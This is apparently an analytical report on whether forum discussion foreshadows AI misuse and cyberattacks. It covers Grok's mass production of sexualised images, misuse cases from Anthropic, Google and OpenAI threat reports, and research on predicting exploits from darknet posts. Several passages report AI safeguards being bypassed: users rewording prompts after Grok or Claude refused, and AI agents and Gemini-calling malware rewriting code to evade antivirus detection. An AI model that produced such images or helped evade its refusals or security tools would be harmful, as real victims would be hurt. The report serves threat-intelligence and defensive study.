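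AI companies have another reason to expect little from these forums. The analysts have seen offenders warn one another not to use models that run on a company's computers, because the company might identify users, and some forums ban members who try. As with offline jailbreaks, most of the misuse that members discuss will therefore never appear in a provider's logs.

### Grok

The largest known episode of image abuse on a commercial AI service happened in public. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X. Anyone could reply to another person's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread.

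By the spring of 2025, people were using Grok to undress women in images. Maiberg (2025), in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, reported this for 404 Media on 6 May, after a tip from a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat. According to Newcombe, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, dozens of users seemed to be involved, and the practice had apparently caught on first in Kenya, where a local news site was already calling it a trend. Later that month, Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* noted that Grok had started refusing such requests after Maiberg's story.

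In August the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, warned xAI that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited", as Deepfake Watch later reported.

The second wave began in December. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for requests that Grok had carried out and dated the earliest recent one to 17 December. It found more on 27 December and hundreds by the 30th. On 29 December X added a feature for altering photos, according to The Independent. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply.

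In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the later images were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children, and its figure was just over three million. X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January.

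Some of this abuse came before Musk's post, but the available samples don't show how much. Bouchaud (2026, *Grok Unleashed*) collected 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January for the non-profit AI Forensics. In 53% of them, people were wearing very little. The sample combines the quiet days with the first two days of the surge, so only a daily breakdown would show when the proportion rose.

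Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives the researcher Genevieve Oh's figure as about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January, but Indicator, a publication about online deception, gives 6,700 as the total for the whole day. Anyone who defines wide harm as a fixed number of images could get a different start date depending on which article they use.

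### Did anyone discuss it elsewhere first?

People were discussing Grok outside X before the surge. On 28 October 2025 PiunikaWeb reported complaints from Reddit users that Grok would no longer make sexual videos from pictures they uploaded. One wrote that almost anything had been possible before 15 October and that xAI had then tightened the limits in stages. These users were evidently describing things they had already done, and they were using a different product, the image and video generator on Grok's own site and app. If anything, their complaints suggested that Grok was becoming harder to misuse, two months before the largest wave of misuse on record.

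WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* describes a collection of links to the separate generator's output, archived since August 2025, and other links shared on a deepfake pornography forum. These links were also by-products, since each led to something Grok had already made. According to heise's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok*, WIRED also found forums where people discussed how to get around Grok's limits. The Quint saw users on Reddit and Discord trading prompts and working out new wording after Grok began to block the old. Neither heise nor The Quint dates those discussions to before the surge.

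No known outside post about the public requests on X is dated earlier than the first known requests, though one may exist in a closed group. People had little need for a forum to learn the method, because an ordinary sentence was enough and everyone could see both the request and the result. Each successful request showed the next person what to write, so the abuse spread much like any other trend on X, and the posts that taught people the method were already instances of misuse.

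The evidence from the darknet came later still. On 7 January, a week after the surge began, the Internet Watch Foundation said its analysts had seen darknet forum users sharing criminal images that the users said they had made with Grok (*Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'*, 2026). *Harm without limits* describes what is probably the same case. One offender posted 16 images, three of which were illegal under UK law, and the foundation could not confirm that Grok had made them. Most users of these forums did not want to use Grok because they feared arrest.

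Journalism gave better warning than forum discussion in this case. Maiberg's May article appeared 239 days before 31 December. This counts as eight months' warning if the matching rule treats the May and December requests as the same technique. The requests were almost identical, but Grok had started refusing them in between, and the December requests surged after X had launched a new feature. If the feature makes it a new technique, the May article was a warning about a different one. Under either rule, X was better placed than any outsider to predict the surge, because it knew when it would launch the feature.

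It is also unclear whether an earlier forum post would have changed anything. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act assessed Grok. She also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### The leads compared

The table gives the lead time in each case, measured from the earliest dated discussion. Lead times for the hopes expressed on forums in 2023 are given as ranges, because the posts could date from any time that year.

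| Case | Earliest dated discussion | Lead to first known misuse | Lead to wide harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift images | 4chan posts, early January 2024 | Zero or negative | 2 to 3 weeks (1 day from Telegram) |
| AI-generated abuse videos | Hopes for interactive video, 2023 | From a few weeks to just over a year | 1 to 3 years |
| Abuse images on chatbot services | Hopes for characters that talk, 2023 | About 1½ to 2½ years | No date for wide harm |
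| Altered photos on X, made by Grok | Press report, 6 May 2025 | Negative | 239 days, or none if the new feature made it a new technique |
| Illegal images attributed to Grok | Darknet posts, reported 7 January 2026 | Zero or negative | About −1 week, measured to the surge on X |

The hopes people expressed in 2023 were the only discussion that came before the first misuse, and they contained no method that anyone could have blocked. When people discussed a technique that worked, someone had already used it. The time between discussion and widespread harm was longer and gave more useful warning, but it varied from a day to years, and five cases are far too few to average.

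These cases are also unusual. Graphika reported on the origin of the Swift images after one post had drawn more than 45 million views, and a study that starts from known incidents always leaves out the warnings that came to nothing. The same contests produced pictures of Eilish, Grande and Watson. If an analyst had issued a warning for each woman the contestants targeted, the platform X would probably have seen most of the warnings as false alarms, even though the generators had failed to block the pictures every time.

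Most image abuse, unlike the famous cases, is not public. *Harm without limits* cites a study by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT in which at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries said that somebody had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes within the past year. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 23,000 images of children. The first figure counts children and the second counts images, but Grok was clearly a small part of the problem.

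A more typical case may be one from Spain in 2023, in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward. Investigators linked 11 boys to making fake nudes of the girls from ordinary photos with "nudify" apps, or to sharing them on WhatsApp and Telegram. Boys who use an app like this have no technique to discuss on a forum beforehand. The nearest thing to forum discussion would be the app's own advertising, which is easy to find. The Quint found adverts for such apps in Meta's public ad library that had reached more than 170,000 Facebook users by January 2025.

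## AI companies' misuse reports: which came first

Anyone who finds an abusive image can try to date it, but the clearest record of most other misuse is in a provider's logs, which outsiders never see. Outsiders have to rely on reports in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI describe some of the accounts they have banned. These reports mainly describe what the offenders did, though many also mention how the company found out. Outside information led to some of the discoveries, usually once the misuse was well under way. Neither Anthropic nor Google describes a case in which a forum post described a technique before anyone had tried it on that company's models.

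### How the cases came to notice

Anthropic's cases are the easiest to count because it presents them one at a time. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (March 2025) describes four, and *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes ten. Anthropic's September 2026 report adds 37, not counting seven Chinese AI companies that tried to copy Claude's abilities. The table sorts the 51 cases by what Anthropic says about how it found them.

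| Report | Cases | Found by Anthropic itself | Found through an outside lead | No route given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| August 2025 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| September 2026 | 37 | 12 | 2 | 23 |
| Total | 51 | 20 | 4 | 27 |

In 27 of the 51 cases, Anthropic does not say how it found the activity, and mostly writes that it "identified" or "discovered" it. Four of the other 24 began with outside information. Public reporting led Anthropic to North Koreans who hold remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, and an independent researcher's lead pointed it to a Telegram bot for romance scams. A research group tipped it off about Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI tipped it off about political posts in Kenya. Anthropic does not say in any of these four cases that its own analysts had read about a technique on a forum.

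Of the 20 internal discoveries, 11 came from detection tools or from threat hunting, in which analysts search the records without waiting for an alarm. One of the 11 began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky virus research. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. For the other nine discoveries, Anthropic mentions only an investigation of its own, which anything could have prompted. The Kenya case was also an internal investigation, and it started with OpenAI's tip.

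Outside leads therefore started at least 4 of the 51 cases, or 8%. If they also started the nine investigations and all 27 unexplained cases, the total would be 40 of 51, or 78%. The true share is probably closer to 8%, because Anthropic credits its partners in several cases and presumably would in others. But if a lead came from a forum that its analysts still read, Anthropic would have good reason not to mention it.

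Google reveals less about its methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which follows hackers and propagandists, published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* in November 2025 and further editions in February and May 2026. The first two editions contain 14 accounts of hacking groups, nearly all linked to governments, that used Google's Gemini models. Several mention that Gemini refused a request, but none explains what first drew Google's attention. Google already follows most of these groups through their attacks, so it may have recognised an email address or a server before anyone looked at the groups' prompts.

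OpenAI's latest cases are scams and influence operations. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a supposed research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. About six weeks earlier, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on accounts promoting a think tank, some of whose listed researchers said they had no connection with it. Both organisations were publicly visible, so an outsider could have become suspicious of them without seeing OpenAI's logs, but only by looking at the operations themselves rather than at discussion of how to run one.

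### Traces outside the services

The next table classifies the Anthropic and Google cases with the most informative outside traces, plus one case with no outside traces. In the last column, "misuse" means use of the reporting company's own models unless another is named.

| Report | Case | Actor | How the company noticed | Outside trace | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Ransomware | Criminal seller | Not stated | Forum adverts from 17 January 2025 | Probably misuse, then adverts |
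| Same | Profiles of data-theft victims | Criminal | Not stated | Demonstration on the forum XSS | Misuse, then post |
| Same | Romance scam bot | Criminal service | Researcher's lead | Public Telegram bot | Misuse, lead, detection |
| Same | False remote workers | North Korean state | Public reporting | Articles about the scheme | Articles, then detection; first misuse undated |
| Same | Fake job interviews | North Korean state | Automatic ban | Addresses in security reports | Ban before any prompt |
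| Same | Malicious software | Russian-speaking developer | Automated analysis | Files on a virus-scanning site | Misuse, then files within two hours |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Radio propaganda | Russian state | Research group's tip | Investigation of the station | Misuse, tip, detection |
| Same | Political posts in Kenya | Local marketer | OpenAI's tip | Activity on ChatGPT | Misuse of ChatGPT, tip, detection |
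| Same | Espionage in Ukraine and Europe | Russian state | Not stated | Microsoft report, July 2026 | Probably misuse, then report |
| Same | Profiling of social media users | Surveillance company | Not stated | Press investigation, February 2023 | Investigation, then misuse |
| Same | Guided rocket | Group in Yemen | Own investigation | None reported | Not applicable |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | Xanthorox chatbot | Criminal seller | Not stated | Forum adverts | Probably misuse, then adverts |
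| Same | Trial of HexStrike-AI | Chinese state | Not stated | Forum talk, August 2025 | Talk, then recorded misuse |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Phone malware that used Gemini | Unknown | Not stated | Report by the security company ESET | Misuse, report, action by Google |

When offenders themselves posted, they were selling or showing off something they had already built, or said they had. Most of the other traces came from journalists, security companies or another provider, and were usually about who the offenders were rather than a technique. The earliest was a February 2023 article by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, which described a surveillance company's product from a leaked brochure. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a very similar system for that company or on its behalf. The article appeared before Claude's public release, so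 it could not have described how to abuse Claude, but it was a good reason to be wary of this customer.

Outside information may also have stopped one group before it sent any prompts. On 22 October 2024, North Korean hackers who pose as recruiters created four Claude accounts. Anthropic's automated systems immediately banned two of the accounts, and the hackers abandoned the other two. The hackers had used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had linked to North Korea. Anthropic does not say whether those findings were public by October 2024 or whether they triggered the bans.

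### Ransomware built with Claude

Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic describes a UK seller who used Claude to write ransomware and did not seem able to write or fix the difficult parts without help. He nevertheless sold working products for $400 to $1,200, depending on how much supporting software the buyer wanted. He advertised on the forums Dread, CryptBB and Nulled, sometimes with video demonstrations, and claimed that the products were for education and research.

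The first advert that Anthropic shows dates from 17 January 2025. If the seller depended on Claude as heavily as Anthropic believes, he must have been using it, or a similar model, before he had anything to sell, so the misuse would have come before the advert. But Anthropic does not say when he made his first request, and sellers on these forums have taken money for products that did not exist, so the advert could have come first.

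The adverts were public for more than six months before Anthropic's report came out. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that they mentioned Claude or AI, so an analyst at an AI company who read them in January might have taken them for ordinary ransomware adverts and learned little. They were more useful as a warning to the buyers' potential victims, but Anthropic mentions no attack by a buyer, so nobody can measure how long before an attack the warning came.

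Late adverts are also less useful here than they were for the criminal chatbots built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI could still have cut off the chatbots' later customers, but the ransomware was finished software that buyers could use without Claude. Anthropic banned the seller's account and built new ways to detect people writing or altering malicious software, but it could not recall what he had already sold.

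Two other cases in the report show the same order. A member of XSS demonstrated how he used Claude to build profiles of people from stolen records of their computer use. His post could have taught other members the method, but he had clearly used it already. In the other case, a Russian-speaking developer's malicious software appeared on VirusTotal, a site that scans uploaded files for viruses, within two hours of Claude generating the code. This is the only precise interval in any of these reports. The upload may have come from a victim, or from the developer checking whether antivirus programs would catch it.

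### Espionage with no known chatter

One case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involves a Russian-speaking espionage group whose methods and targets match public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group associated with the Russian state. The group planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian ministries, European defence bodies and makers of drone parts. It used Claude at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware, and altered the malware until they no longer did.

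Anthropic mentions no forum post, advert or other public discussion of how the group used AI. Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on part of the campaign, in which the group reached some victims through hotel Wi-Fi, but those attacks had already happened. Anthropic does not say whether it had found the group by then or whether Microsoft's report helped.

Anthropic reported no forum chatter linked to the group, as one would expect of spies, who have nothing to sell. This is weaker evidence of silence than it seems, though, because Anthropic doesn't say that anyone searched the forums for traces of the group.

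State-linked users share techniques too, but they can do it inside their own organisations. A local state security bureau in China used Claude to produce daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same, including a prompt. Anthropic learned of the manual because the bureau had written it with Claude's help. The manual served the same purpose as a forum tutorial, but a researcher who reads forums would never have seen it.

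Weapons work is also private. Anthropic points out that governments, United Nations panels and other investigators have traditionally uncovered such work from recovered hardware and public sources. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired it, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had apparently failed. An outside observer might have spotted the launch, but by then much of the misuse had taken place.

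### A radio station and a tip

Radio Lengo Songo is a radio station in the Central African Republic. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that follows the Russian mercenary group Wagner, found that the group created and funded the station in 2017. A Russian-speaking user in the capital, Bangui, later had Claude write the station's daily pro-Russian content in the style of a local journalist. The user also had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia.

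All Eyes on Wagner prompted Anthropic's review with a tip and independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic does not say whether the tip mentioned Claude. It may not have needed to, because a provider that knows whom to look for can search its own records. The tip came after the misuse but before Anthropic detected it, so it was useful even though it gave no warning of first use.

By then the content was on the air every day. Anthropic rates the reach of influence operations on a six-step scale, and this one got a four, the highest score in the report. The romance scam bot, which Anthropic also learned about from an outsider, had more than 10,000 users a month. The Kenya operation got a one, the lowest score, and the tip about it came from OpenAI, which had seen a returning offender on its own service. Three cases prove little, but it makes sense that another AI company can notice misuse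 before it is popular enough for the public to notice.

Tips between companies could be useful fairly often, because offenders move between models. OpenAI made this point in February 2026 about a Chinese influence operator. In October 2025 it had described an operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. A technique's first use on one company's model can therefore be a warning for other companies, even if nobody has discussed it online.

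### When misuse is the warning

The logs can also give warning of harm elsewhere. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a group that used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all the accounts it had found. Anyone who saw the searches in time could have warned the targets, but Google does not say whether it warned them.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about influence operations. A social media company usually sees an operation only once its posts are circulating, while an AI company may see people plan it and write the material. Anthropic found a network of about 70 fake news sites before it had a real audience. That may have been luck as much as early detection, since most of the influence operations in the report attracted little genuine interest.

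Malicious software is sometimes discovered while its author is still testing it. In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group identified a program that prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. The program could not yet break into anything, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. The discovery gave some warning of attacks on real victims, but no warning of the misuse of Gemini, because the program was already misusing it when Google found it.

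### What sellers advertise and what Google sees

Google Threat Intelligence Group reads English- and Russian-language criminal forums and also investigates misuse of Gemini, so it can compare adverts with actual use. In November 2025 it reported that the market for criminal AI tools had matured that year, with subscriptions, free versions with advertising, and higher prices for extra features. The report lists six kinds of capability that sellers offered.

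| Advertised on forums | Gemini use described in the same report |
|---|---|
| Help with phishing | State-linked groups wrote and translated messages to deceive targets |
| Research on targets | They looked up organisations and ways into their systems |
| Programming help | They debugged code and had Gemini explain unfamiliar systems |
| Malicious software | They asked for harmful code, and some programs called Gemini while running |
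| Attacks on software flaws | They researched flaws and how to use them |
| Deepfakes and other images | A North Korean group used deepfakes, but Google does not name the tool |

The close match between the two columns is weak evidence that adverts predict misuse. The categories are so broad that almost any chatbot would fit most of them, and nearly every notable tool claimed to help with phishing, which criminals have always wanted. The sellers' customers are mainly criminals, whereas most of the Gemini users in the report worked for governments. Both columns also describe roughly the same period, so they can't show whether the adverts or the misuse came first.

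Individual adverts can be misleading. Sellers promoted a chatbot called Xanthorox as a custom model that ran on its own computers. An analyst who believed them would have had no reason to check any provider's logs. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and Google shut down the accounts behind it. Google does not explain how its investigation began, but the adverts are the obvious starting point. If so, this is a good example of forum monitoring helping a company find misuse that was already under way.

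Whether an advert seems to come before real use can depend on which company's reports you read. Google wrote in February 2026 that it had found a tool advertised as creating autonomous AI agents, but no evidence of such abilities in real use. Anthropic had documented a largely autonomous hacking campaign three months earlier.

Google's reports describe later activity involving HexStrike-AI, the security tool that forum users discussed in late August 2025. Towards the end of that year, a Chinese state group known as APT31 told Gemini that it was trying out the tool, and had it analyse possible attacks on specific American targets. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen another suspected Chinese group use HexStrike-AI against a Japanese technology company.

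HexStrike-AI is the clearest case in these reports of forum discussion coming before misuse recorded by a provider. If APT31 made its requests in the last three months of 2025, the discussion came between about five weeks and four months earlier. But HexStrike-AI was free public software, so APT31 did not need a criminal forum to learn about it, and Google could have watched for it from its release. The requests Google describes also may not have been the first of their kind.

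Other software was also public before it was misused. The May report describes suspected Chinese groups using or trying to use programs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to open paid AI accounts automatically or to share many accounts between users. The groups could only get these programs after they were published, so this order was guaranteed. The order does not show how many such programs are never misused. For these techniques, though, GitHub would have been a better place to look for warning than a darknet forum.

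The most valuable advance notice in Google's reports was of a planned attack. Google saw several well-known criminals planning to break into many systems through a flaw unknown to the software's maker. It told the maker and may have prevented the attack. Google is confident that an AI model helped find the flaw, though it does not think the model was Gemini. It does not say where it saw the planning. If the planning was on a forum, discussion gave warning of the attack but not of the AI misuse, because the criminals had already used AI to prepare the attack.

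### What the companies leave out

The companies choose which cases to publish, and their criteria vary. Anthropic described the cases in its March 2025 report as "representative of broader patterns", but chose those in its September 2026 report for being notable and novel. Choosing novel cases probably makes earlier discussion look rarer than it is, because a technique already discussed on forums is less likely to seem new. A case of someone copying a jailbreak from Reddit, as many WildChat users did, would hardly be notable enough to include.

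The reports also leave out misuse that the companies never found. The counts here could therefore omit cases in which forum users discussed a technique before using it. A company that did not read the forums would be especially likely to miss such cases.

The biggest gap in these reports is that no case gives dates for both the first discussion of a technique and its first use on the provider's service, so nobody can calculate a lead time from them. The ransomware case includes an advert but not the first request. Anthropic describes a nine-month Chinese campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases, but mentions no outside discussion. In some cases the company itself may not know when the technique was first used, because the relevant logs have expired.

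AI companies also want to show that their detection works, which gives them a reason to emphasise the cases they found themselves. They still disclose some failures. Anthropic admits that Claude refused to compile a report for Chinese police but gave similar help when the user reworded the request, and that the operator of the virus-research platform was back within days of the ban. These admissions make the accounts of what offenders did more believable, but they don't show what first led the company to look.

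## Software flaws and cyberattacks: prediction from forum posts

For software flaws, researchers can often find the dates that the AI companies' reports leave out, because most known flaws have a number in a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Microsoft, the US National Vulnerability Database and darknet forum users all referred to one flaw in Microsoft Office as CVE-2017-0199. A researcher can search for that number in an archive of posts and in records of attacks, then calculate the time between a post and an attack.

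*The Race Between Security Professionals and Adversaries* (Ladd, 2017), a study for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, found that criminals openly quote CVE numbers. Having a common name for a flaw saves them time too.

Even so, few posts on these forums mention a CVE number. *HackerSignal* (Ampel and Samtani, 2026) combined 7.45 million documents from forums, exploit archives and official databases, and fewer than 0.1% of the 6.97 million forum posts contained one. Nearly half of the forum posts came from a collection of darknet markets, where few people discuss software flaws, but the share of posts with a CVE number was just as low on the hacking forum Antichat.

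Ampel and Samtani also tested whether software could link a text to the right flaw without the number, choosing from 340,536 official descriptions. The best method ranked the right flaw first for 49% of the test texts and in the top ten for 77%. These texts were fairly formal, such as bug reports and notes on software fixes, so posts in forum slang would probably be harder to match. Some failures came from nicknames like "Log4Shell", which the official descriptions don't use.

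### The CAUSE programme

Much of the research on predicting attacks from forum posts is connected to a programme called the Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, briefed potential contractors on CAUSE in January 2015. According to Federal News Network (2015), earlier IARPA research had shown that public data could predict disease outbreaks and political crises, and the agency wanted to apply the same approach to cyberattacks.

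Robert Rahmer, who managed CAUSE, complained in Nextgov's *Peering into the cyber future* (2015) that the security industry had "invested heavily in analyzing the effects or symptoms of cyberattacks" instead of their causes. The programme was meant to last three and a half years, and American Security Today reported that one contract, with BAE Systems, was worth about $11.4 million.

CAUSE also gave researchers dated records of attacks on real companies, which people who study forums usually lack. Sarkar and colleagues used these records to test their forecasts.

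### Alerts from Twitter and the darknet

*Early Warnings of Cyber Threats in Online Discussions* (Sapienza, Shakarian and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that looked for new words. Every hour it collected tweets from 69 security experts and discarded ordinary words and familiar technical terms. It kept any new word that appeared alongside a term such as "botnet" or "phishing", then searched nearly 200 hacking and fraud sites for it. The system could issue an alert even if the word appeared on none of those sites.

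Between September 2016 and January 2017, the system issued 661 alerts. Five people with security expertise assessed each one, and a majority judged about 84% of the alerts relevant, meaning that the alert's word was strongly related to an imminent or current threat. The assessors could search Google for attacks before, during or after the alert, so an alert about a break-in already in the news could count as relevant. The system was therefore good at picking the names of threats out of tweets, but the 84% doesn't measure how often an alert came before an attack.

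The alerts were not independent. The word "mirai" alone triggered 94 of them, and 11 words together triggered 195. Sapienza and colleagues do not report how many attacks the system missed or its average lead time, and they left the comparison with a simpler method to future work.

Sapienza and colleagues' main example of a successful warning was Mirai, malicious software that takes over internet-connected cameras and home routers and uses them to flood a target with traffic. On 21 October 2016, attackers used it against Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, and made Twitter, Netflix and PayPal unreachable. The first alert came on 5 September, 46 days earlier, although Sapienza and colleagues report 49 days.

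That alert came entirely from experts' tweets, and the system found no mention of Mirai on the darknet at the time. On 30 September somebody published Mirai's source code on a darknet forum, and the system reported this the next day. The darknet gave three weeks' warning of the attack on Dyn, less than half as much as Twitter did.

Three weeks' warning is still useful, and the post deserved attention because it contained working code. But the tweets of 5 September had already described a new botnet, a network of hijacked devices, so the warning came after the first use. The alert consisted of a word, some counts and a few related terms. It named no target, so it would have given Dyn little reason to expect an attack.

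The system's alerts about stolen data can come before the news of a breach but after the theft itself. It flagged the dating site AdultFriendFinder one day before the press reported a huge data breach there, but the posts it found were about how to get data that thieves had already taken. Its alert for another adult site came a day after newspapers reported the story.

### Forecasting from the mood of posts

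Deb and colleagues ran a more demanding test by using their mood scores, drawn from 432,060 posts, to forecast attacks on the two defence companies. The forecasts covered malicious software on a company device, visits to harmful websites, and harmful emails. Each forecast named a time and counted as correct if an event of the predicted kind happened within a set number of hours of that time, ranging from 21 to 39 depending on the kind.

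They scored the forecasts by precision and recall, which here is the share of actual events that the forecasts caught. If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, the F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A score of 1 is perfect, and a method does badly if either number is low.

There were 42 comparisons, covering two companies, three kinds of event and seven months. Forecasts based on a forum's mood were the best in 15 (36%). In 23, the best forecast came from one of two simple models that used no forum posts. One used only the company's past attacks, and the other added the day of the week.

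The 15 wins are less impressive because many forums competed in each comparison. Eight different forums came first at least once, and nobody could have known beforehand which one to trust. One forum won five times, with at least one win for each company, so its posts may have had real predictive value. Forums also did worse over time, winning 11 of the 18 comparisons from July to September 2017 but only 4 of the 24 after that, perhaps partly because of the forum closures.

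The scores also depended heavily on how often attacks happened. In November 2017 one company found malicious software on its devices 27 times, and the best forum signal predicted 89% of these events with a precision of 63%. With so many events in a month, even a forecast for a random day would often have been close to an event. In January 2018 there was only one event, and the best forum signal predicted it but issued 37 warnings in doing so.

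None of these forecasts describes a technique. A company that expects a harmful email on Tuesday still doesn't know what to block.

### Forecasting from who replies to whom

For their full analysis in *Mining user interaction patterns in the darkweb to predict enterprise cyber incidents* (2019), Sarkar, Almukaynizi and colleagues studied how people on 53 forums interacted. They identified "experts", users who had mentioned flaws in widely discussed software and received many replies over the previous three months. They then measured how closely these experts were connected to the people posting each day. Their most successful measure was the probability that someone following replies at random would move from an expert to an ordinary user.

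For harmful emails at one company, this measure gave a precision of 0.44, a recall of 0.65 and an F1 score of 0.53. Sarkar and colleagues compared it with random guessing, which scored between 0.34 and 0.37. But the company received harmful emails on 32 of the 92 test days, so a model that raised an alarm every day would have had a precision of 0.35, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.52.

The forecasts were somewhat better than random guessing. Their precision and recall imply alarms on about 47 days, 21 of which were attack days, whereas 47 randomly chosen days would have included about 16. Even if this improvement holds up, five more correct alarms in three months is a small gain from monitoring 53 forums.

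Results were better in weeks with more than five attacks. In those weeks, the measure with the highest F1 score had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.63. Sarkar and colleagues take this as evidence that forums can help predict attacks at such times. But a company would need to know in advance which weeks would have that many attacks, and precision naturally rises when more days have attacks.

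They also examined CVE-2017-0199, a Microsoft Office flaw. Microsoft released a fix on 11 April 2017, darknet discussion started on the 12th, and the targeted company received its next harmful email on the 13th. The model missed the attacks on 13 and 14 April but predicted those on 26, 27 and 28 April. It had little chance of catching the early ones because it used only forum activity that was at least a week old, and the discussion started just a day before the first attack. Timing is the only link between the discussion and the attacks, since Sarkar and colleagues do not show that any of these emails used the flaw.

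### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

Researchers have had more success using forum posts to predict which flaws attackers will use than when they will attack. For *DarkEmbed*, Tavabi, Goyal and colleagues started with about 2.5 million posts in 17 languages, written between 2010 and August 2017. They kept posts that mentioned a CVE number and removed any that appeared after attackers had begun using the flaw. That left 4,898 posts about 1,886 flaws. Attackers later exploited 149 (8%) of those flaws.

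They trained a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers that reflected how its words were used, and a second program to predict exploitation from those numbers. The second program reached an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.60 for the best method based on word counts. Flagging every flaw would have scored about 0.15, so this result is far stronger evidence than the attack forecasts. Adding the flaw's official severity rating and whether exploit code was public raised the score to 0.74.

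The posts may account for only part of the program's success. Attackers later exploited 14 of the 19 flaws whose posts mentioned Adobe's Flash software, but none of the 30 whose posts mentioned Android. The program could have learned much of this difference from the product's name, which is also in the official description. Tavabi and colleagues compared different ways of reading the posts but did not test a model that used the product and severity without the posts.

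They also counted a flaw as exploited if Metasploit, a toolkit for security testers, included an attack on it. That shows somebody had written working code, but a criminal may never have used it. Tavabi and colleagues cite research that found that less than 3% of all flaws are exploited in real attacks. The 8% for discussed flaws suggests that discussion is a sign of danger, but the looser definition of "exploited" probably accounts for some of the difference.

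When so few flaws are used, even a good model produces many false alarms. Suppose attackers will use 30 out of 1,000 flaws, and a model correctly flags 90% of these but wrongly flags 13% of the others. It will flag 153 flaws, of which attackers will use 27, a precision of 18%. This may be acceptable to a company choosing which of the 1,000 flaws to fix first, since fixing 153 is much less work than fixing them all.

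### Ahead of publication or ahead of attack

Some widely quoted figures about early warning measure the lead over official publication, not over attacks. Ladd studied 12,517 flaws that entered the National Vulnerability Database in 2016 and 2017, and found that about 75% had appeared online beforehand, with a median lead of seven days. Attackers may have used a flaw before its first mention, long after the database listed it, or never.

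Most of the early mentions came from the companies that made the software, which announced a flaw while the database was still preparing its entry. Ladd found only 659 of the flaws, about 5%, on criminal forums and similar sites before official publication, and noted that posts there often copied researchers' reports.

A forum post that appears before a flaw's official database entry may still give no early warning, as happened with Dirty Cow, a flaw in the Linux operating system. Security researchers announced it on 19 October 2016. Within two days somebody had posted a Russian translation of a report on a criminal forum, and the official database entry followed on 10 November. The post came about 20 days before the database entry but up to two days after the public announcement, so a defender who followed security news would have gained nothing by reading the forum.

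### How quickly attacks come now

Recent figures on how quickly attackers use new flaws seem to contradict each other. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws for which the security company VulnCheck first recorded exploitation in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to the earliest evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reported an estimate by Google's security company Mandiant that attacks begin, on average, seven days before a fix exists.

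Both figures can be right, because VulnCheck counts from when the CVE entry appears and Mandiant counts from when the fix does. VulnCheck's figure is also a median, while Mandiant's is a mean, and a few attacks long before a fix can make a mean negative. Mandiant's average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

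The full distribution in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) is more informative than any average.

| Time from publication to earliest evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication or within a day | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
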